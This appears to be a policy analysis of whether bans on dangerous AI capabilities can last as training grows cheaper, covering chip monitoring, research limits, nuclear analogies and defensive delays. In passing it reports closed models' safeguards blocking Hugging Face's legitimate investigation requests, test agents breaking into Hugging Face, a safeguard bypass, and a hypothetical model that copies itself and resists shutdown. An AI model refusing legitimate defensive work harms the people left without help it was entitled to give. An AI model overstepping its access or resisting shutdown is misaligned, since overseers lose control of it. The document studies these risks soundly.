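An AI system's research produced nanochat's record of 9 March 2026, which cut the training time by 11%. The leaderboard notes describe that research as "fully autonomous". Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. If it used a single server of eight H100s, like the record runs, the two days cost about $1,150.

The new recipe also used 8% less training text for each weight in the model, which accounts for most of the time saved. The agent therefore reduced the number of operations as well as the training time.

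A second round produced the later record of 1.65 hours. When asked online whether the system had done anything beyond tuning settings, Karpathy answered that he had told it to look for ideas in the GPT-2 speedrun's code and that it had written changes to the model's architecture, some of which helped (achierius and karpathy, 2026). At the pace METR estimated for the speedrun's contestants, people would need about 320 hours to achieve a gain as large as the one from these two rounds. This figure overstates the labour saved, because nanochat was a newer program and easier to improve.

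AI agents' contributions to the speedrun itself have been less impressive. METR found that four of the 77 records up to March 2026 credited an AI agent, each alongside a person. All four used imported or adapted ideas, none of them deep, though one agent did find that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR adds that recent human records look much the same, and that nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

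In one of its early experiments, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and the agents proposed no genuinely new training rule. Agents in a later Prime Intellect test were very careful, though this doesn't show that they were original. In 62 of about 100 runs, they measured the random variation between training runs themselves instead of trusting the figure in their instructions, which was slightly too large. Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 did best.

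Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. They also say that automating this kind of research is already practical. The problem was well specified, as the search for faster training is, so the result is weaker evidence about research in which nobody can score an idea quickly.

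Agents can lower C without having original ideas. Most of the speedrun's gain came from imported and adapted ideas, and an agent can try hundreds of these on a small model on its own.

AI systems that can do this research weaken a limit on human researchers, which works because few people have the skill and each can do only one job at a time. People can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow. Scher points out that a covert project needs both experts and compute until AI systems can do the research, and only compute after that. The draft lets existing models stay in use, so their research ability would remain available under a ban. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the path to superintelligence substantially. The nanochat result casts some doubt on that judgment, although an 11%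 saving on a tiny model is far from disproving it.

In the example above, agents that doubled the remaining 10% of research effort would cut the wait from 71 years to 36. The sixteen chips would have to run both the agents and their experiments, which limits how much a very small group gains.

Scher considers several ways to keep permitted models from doing forbidden research. An agreement could require that code make up no more than 5% of a new model's training data, and that the model score poorly on tests of AI research. Authorities could restrict AI chips to running approved models, or screen what users ask models to do. He notes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people.

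Each measure has a weakness. A limit on code would make new models worse at programming, one of their main uses, and would not affect models people already have. Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. Screening and approved lists work only on monitored chips, and running a model takes so few chips that people could use unmonitored ones.

### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they argue that if governments limit only compute, better methods will keep raising capability until even consumer computers are dangerous. Governments would then have to either monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues don't want, or give up the ban.

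Critics can answer that the research rules are intrusive too. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the dangers, and says some of his mechanisms would need extreme care. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which they consider a greater threat to freedom. That reply depends on superintelligence being near and controllable enough for someone to rule with it, so it does little to justify a ban on a narrower capability such as hacking.

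Restricting research would also sacrifice useful savings. More efficient training and chips make medical and scientific models cheaper and reduce the electricity that data centres use. The exemption for applications preserves only some of these savings, since many come from general methods. Barnett accepts the loss in exchange for safer development. Slower progress would, however, spare lawful users some of the annual cuts in their training limit, and anyone who objects to the lost efficiency has to compare it with the burden of those cuts.

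Secret state programmes are a more serious problem. A government can hide researchers in military facilities, protect them from prosecution and give them more than sixteen chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort, but admit that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary hardware.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development. Each keeps to the agreement as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As compute grows during the pause, a secret programme can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on the example's inputs and are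 not forecasts, but the model gives a reason to limit the growth of chip stocks even if research restrictions work well.

Finally, methods already published would stay available. Proponents mostly accept this, since their aim is to stop further progress. But if a hidden group could cut the compute needed tenfold by combining known methods, as the speedrun's contestants did, the gap would shrink from a factor of 2,500 to 250. With research effort at 10% and progress proportional to it, sixteen chips would then be enough after 50 years instead of 71.

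### Limiting publication instead

A milder rule would let research continue but restrict who learns the results. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations submit their findings for review before publication, with automated checks to speed up the review. Companies could also better protect their unpublished methods and data. Outsiders would then depend on open research, which he thinks may be several months behind the leading companies.

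American law has precedents for restricting research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use their inventions, and it has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. The courts have never settled whether automatic secrecy violates freedom of speech. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule.

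Scientists have also limited their own research, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Such restraint is harder to imagine in AI while companies and volunteers compete to train models faster.

A publication limit slows the fall in C only for people who did not make the discoveries themselves. They would have to rediscover each method, steal it or hire someone who knows it. The limit therefore suits a ban meant mainly to keep criminals and small groups from a capability. It is much less effective against a state that can spy on companies, and Scher warns that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

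Secrecy would also make C harder to estimate from public models. A regulator who saw only published work would think insiders were further from the banned level than they were. Review before publication partly solves this, because reviewers see submitted methods that the public does not, but only if companies must also report methods they don't plan to publish.

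## Recognising when a ban no longer works, and what remains possible

A government would probably not learn that a possession ban had failed until some time afterwards, because its best measurements come from people who obey the ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) therefore advises governments to prepare before they see a clear warning. Falling costs do not necessarily spread a technology to everyone who can afford it, since few of the countries able to enrich uranium have built bombs. But what restrained those countries would do less to restrain criminals or to stop people copying software. A ban that eventually fails can still be worth having if it gives people time to build defences, though it is unclear what those defences would be for superintelligence.

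### What an overseer should watch

**The least compute known to reach levels just below the banned one.** Nobody can lawfully measure C, the least compute that reaches the banned level, but people are still allowed to train models slightly below that level. The ban is close to failing when the least compute known to produce those models approaches the legal limit or U, the most compute someone can gather unnoticed. The known figure is probably too high, as it was for GPT-2 before the speedrun. If an overseer's figure is ten times too high, the warning comes a year late when C falls tenfold a year, and about two years late when it falls threefold. A government could pay researchers to find the true minimum, but they would have to invent the methods the ban is meant to suppress and keep them secret.

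**The stock of unmonitored chips.** Barnett points out that enough untracked chips can defeat a ban even if inspectors track most of the world's supply. On the assumptions used earlier, a level that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 40,000 H100s running for a year, or 0.2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in existence at the end of 2025. Inspectors can't rule out a hidden run if that many chips are unaccounted for and could work together. After two years in which C falls threefold a year, about 4,400 missing chips would be enough. Estimates of missing chips also come late. Grunewald and Fist didn't publish their figure for chips smuggled into China in 2024 until the middle of 2025.

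As the lag between closed and open-weight models shrinks, governments have less time to respond to a new closed model. The ban has failed for practical purposes when an open-weight model reaches the banned level, or comes close enough for a cheap upgrade to close the gap. The first is easy to see, but by then it is too late to act. Public evidence of hacking ability arrives even later. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* explains that software companies usually wait 90 days before they disclose a new flaw, or about 45 days after a fix, so published flaws trail what the models can find.

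An overseer can predict years ahead when lowering the cluster limit would bring it down to consumer hardware. If the limit starts at sixteen H100-equivalents and falls as fast as C, it reaches the speed of a high-end gaming card in about four years if C falls threefold a year, or two years if C falls tenfold a year. After that, the government has to inspect private homes or let its safety margin shrink. The prediction depends on the assumed rate, and a hidden group with 1,000 chips may have reached the banned level before then.

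### Barnett's closing window

Barnett asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. He assumes restraints much like those in the draft treaty, which also came from his institute. He describes fifteen developments that could make such restraints impractical and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| What fails | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
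|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | owners defeat the monitoring | existing chips go untracked; new production goes untracked | |
| Compute thresholds | | developers spread training over small sites; research restrictions fail | algorithms improve; new kinds of AI, or heavier computing at run time, need less training |
| Keeping dangerous models from existing | | | someone trains one; its weights get out; one runs and copies itself without human help |
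| Political support | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations | society comes to depend on AI; rivalry or war divides the main powers | |

Algorithmic progress is in the last column because governments can collect chips but can't erase a method from people's memories or retrieve every copy of a program. Skills that leading AI companies have never written down could still be lost, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argue about bomb design. Barnett's rating therefore suits published methods better than company secrets.

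The developments also reinforce one another. If a government has lost track of many chips, each improvement in algorithms gives more of their owners enough compute for a dangerous model. If a company trains a model that can automate AI research, limits on human researchers become much less effective.

Barnett sees no clear point of no return for any of this. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to tell whether a model could drive dangerous AI research by itself. Governments might recognise the threshold only after passing it, so he wants them to act early. He recommends that they:

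- find existing chips and require new ones to report their location
- sell small buyers access to chips in the cloud rather than the chips themselves
- keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places
- develop ways to tell training from other computing
- make developers report dangerous capabilities
- begin talks between the United States and China

### What it costs to act too soon

The tools take time to build, which is a better reason to start early than the lack of a visible threshold. There was no visible threshold five years ago either, so its absence is a weak guide to timing, and it doesn't help a government decide how much to give up. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin counting chips in data centres immediately, but most of the other methods they review need years of research. They think one design, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, could be ready in less than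 two years and then fitted to existing chips.

Delaying a ban can also shorten the time it holds. Suppose C now falls tenfold a year, a ban would slow this to threefold, and a hidden developer with sixteen chips needs C to fall 2,500-fold to reach the banned level. A ban that starts today holds against that developer for 7.1 years. If it starts in a year, C must still fall 250-fold, which takes another five years, so the developer reaches the level about thirteen months earlier. If the ban didn't slow the fall at all, starting it earlier wouldn't change when the developer reached the level. Delay would do far more harm if a company trained a model at the banned level in the meantime.

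Barnett describes his recommendations as preparations that impose relatively small burdens and do not stop anyone from developing AI. But universities and small firms that now own chips would have to rent them from large companies, and governments could use the location checks for other purposes.

Restricting models can do more harm when the danger is not yet well understood. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a report that someone could bypass their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions eighteen days later. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), Anthropic then published tests of the same technique on less capable commercial models, which raised doubts about what the restrictions had achieved. Organisations now have to plan for suddenly losing models they rely on.

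This makes the early preparations easier to justify than an early ban. A government can dismantle a chip registry it doesn't need, but recovering untracked chips is harder if it needs a registry and never built one. A ban imposed years too early denies people useful models for those years.

### Whether cheap means widespread

Many people might be able to reach a banned level even if few of them do. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. A uranium bomb needs an unusually high share of one isotope, which a gas centrifuge separates by spinning uranium gas very fast. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

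The cost of enriching uranium for a bomb had fallen enormously. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and it would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. American officials had foreseen this. A declassified report published by the National Security Archive (2012) shows that a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission had warned more than fifty years earlier that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build.

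Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so being able to enrich uranium with few resources did not by itself lead to the widespread acquisition of nuclear weapons.

Others dispute how easy it was for the countries that wanted weapons to make centrifuges. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary of a presentation, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make them unaided and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If so, export controls still had purchases to block. The two accounts partly concern different countries, because Kemp's list includes Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges and never built bombs. If both are right, the restraint was partly luck, because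 many of the countries best able to build weapons had little wish to. Kemp would keep export controls for more advanced centrifuges, and thinks export controls helped to stop countries with poorly run research programmes, such as Libya.

In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp attributes most of the restraint to motives. Many states were content to know that they could build a bomb if they needed one. They also valued their trade and security ties with countries that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, and most had promised by treaty not to acquire them. He worries most about isolated states and those that fear for their survival. Motives can change. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) notes that Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates are developing nuclear energy in a region whose instability may give them reasons to want weapons.

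Inspection and penalties supported these motives, but they took great effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and even military confrontation. It argues that enforcement was possible at all because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

A criminal group has signed no treaty and has no trade agreement to lose. There are far more private groups than states, so a ban could fail even if almost all of these groups showed restraint. A country that builds a centrifuge plant has to enrich new uranium for every bomb, whereas someone who trains one model can give perfect copies to thousands of people. Chips, the physical bottleneck for AI, have many legal uses, and running a finished model takes only a few chips.

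When a ban no longer limits access, a lack of motive may still limit the misuse of some capabilities. Ordinary criminals can make money from hacking, so if many people had access, many would probably use it. Far fewer people want to start a pandemic, but one person might be enough. With superintelligence, the greatest danger may come from developers who mean no harm and wrongly believe that they can control it. Threats of punishment do little to deter people who expect to succeed and become very powerful.

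### A ban that only has to buy time

The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks trying to contain dangerous AI capabilities indefinitely is a mistake. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains a little uranium. She says AI develops this way, while nuclear technology did not. Cheaper centrifuges weaken her contrast somewhat because they made enrichment easier, although they did not reduce the uranium a bomb needs.

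Toner proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will be able to do, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. During that time, software companies could repair their products, hospitals could prepare for attacks, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting the capability earlier. She supports modest delays for that reason, but thinks a permanent regime would become ineffective and oppressive.

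Heim and Pilz earlier described a similar "critical period" before small groups can reproduce a leader's model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because restricting its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that whether a capability is too dangerous depends on how well a society can absorb the harm. A possession ban could therefore succeed by lasting until people no longer need it, if defences improve enough before C falls to U. However, Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested".

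Toner says her argument does not cover the risk that AI escapes human control. Society has often adapted to bad people getting more powerful tools, but it has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. A temporary ban on superintelligence would help only if researchers used the time to learn how to control it, or to show that it can't be controlled. Defenders of such a ban need a different plan for using the delay than they would for hacking or biological weapons.

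### What two or five years would allow

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much defenders can do with a short delay. In April 2026 the company gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The aim was to repair the flaws before attackers had similar models.

Finding flaws proved much faster than fixing them. The public count on 22 May, quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 disclosed flaws, 97 of which Anthropic knew to be fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the project had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. It also cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who counted 5,276 confirmed flaws and only 217 public fixes. Some developers may have made repairs without announcing them. But people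 have to check each report, and many reports waste their time. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from the project and found that 19 described no security flaw.

Garrity's count works out to roughly 31 fixes a month over seven months. At that pace, fixing the other 5,059 confirmed flaws would take more than thirteen years. Fixing them in two years would take 211 fixes a month, nearly seven times the pace so far, while fixing them in five years would take 84 a month, less than three times that pace.

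The task is larger if the unchecked reports are as reliable as the checked ones. About 72% of the entries in Anthropic's register were confirmed and distinct, which suggests some 27,000 real flaws. Fixing them all would take about 1,130 repairs a month over two years, or 450 a month over five. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, up from a monthly average of around 100 the year before. One rich company can therefore work at the necessary speed on its own products. Volunteers who maintain hundreds of separate projects would need money and staff to do the same.

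Defenders don't have to fix every flaw. According to Hackaday, a US government list of flaws known to be under attack includes only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 recorded this year. Attackers with better AI might use many more, but defenders could still achieve a lot in two years if they chose the right flaws to fix. A longer delay would help most where the work is slow for other reasons. Hospitals and water companies have to test each repair before they install it, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) says training enough security staff could take years. In biology, two years might be enough to extend DNA screening and stockpile masks, but developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs could easily take more than five.

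Whether a ban can provide that time depends on how fast C falls. If the capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, C must fall 40-fold before a hidden group with 1,000 H100s can start a one-year run. The ban stops the group for two years only if C falls by less than 6.3-fold a year, and for five years only if it falls by less than 2.1-fold a year. The evidence for large models makes a rate below 6.3-fold plausible, but 2.1-fold is near the bottom of the likely range, so a government that wants five years would have to slow research or find more of the hidden chips.

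Ee and Kraprayoon warn that people can waste the time a delay gives them. They draw a comparison with China's Covid policy, which kept the virus out for two years but left many elderly people poorly vaccinated when restrictions ended. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn AI models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. They also concede that delay keeps useful models from the public and makes a developer's claims harder to check.

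### Fallbacks after a ban fails

If a company has trained a model at the banned level but still holds the only copies, governments can try to control its use. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. Elsewhere, inspectors would need to detect forbidden work on AI chips or ensure that the chips run only approved models. Governments could not rely on deleting the model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips and no developer can yet prove that it has destroyed them all. Once a copy leaks, inspectors have to monitor every cluster big enough to run it. Sixteen H100s can run a model with a trillion weights, so the draft treaty's cluster limit would be too high.

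A less demanding fallback is to **control access**. The developer keeps the weights private and decides who may use the model, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. This requires good security and careful checks on customers, but no international count of chips. Access control works only until someone else builds or publishes an equally capable model. CyberScoop says controls on models with strong hacking abilities "can only ever be a temporary solution", and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that, according to most assessments, China will match the leading models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. The controls can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

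When anyone can get the model, governments can still punish harmful use and control the things an attack needs besides software. A person who designs a dangerous virus with AI may still have to order DNA from a company that can refuse. Hacking depends on fewer such things. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws within a day on average, while the median time to fully repair flaws known to be under attack is 43 days. To punish an attacker, police also have to identify him and reach him in the country where he lives.

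None of these fallbacks would do much against a superintelligence that nobody can control, because they depend on a human user who can be punished or a developer who is still in charge of access. Barnett considers a dangerous model that could copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and destroying electronics with pulses from high-altitude explosions, and warns that even those might not work.
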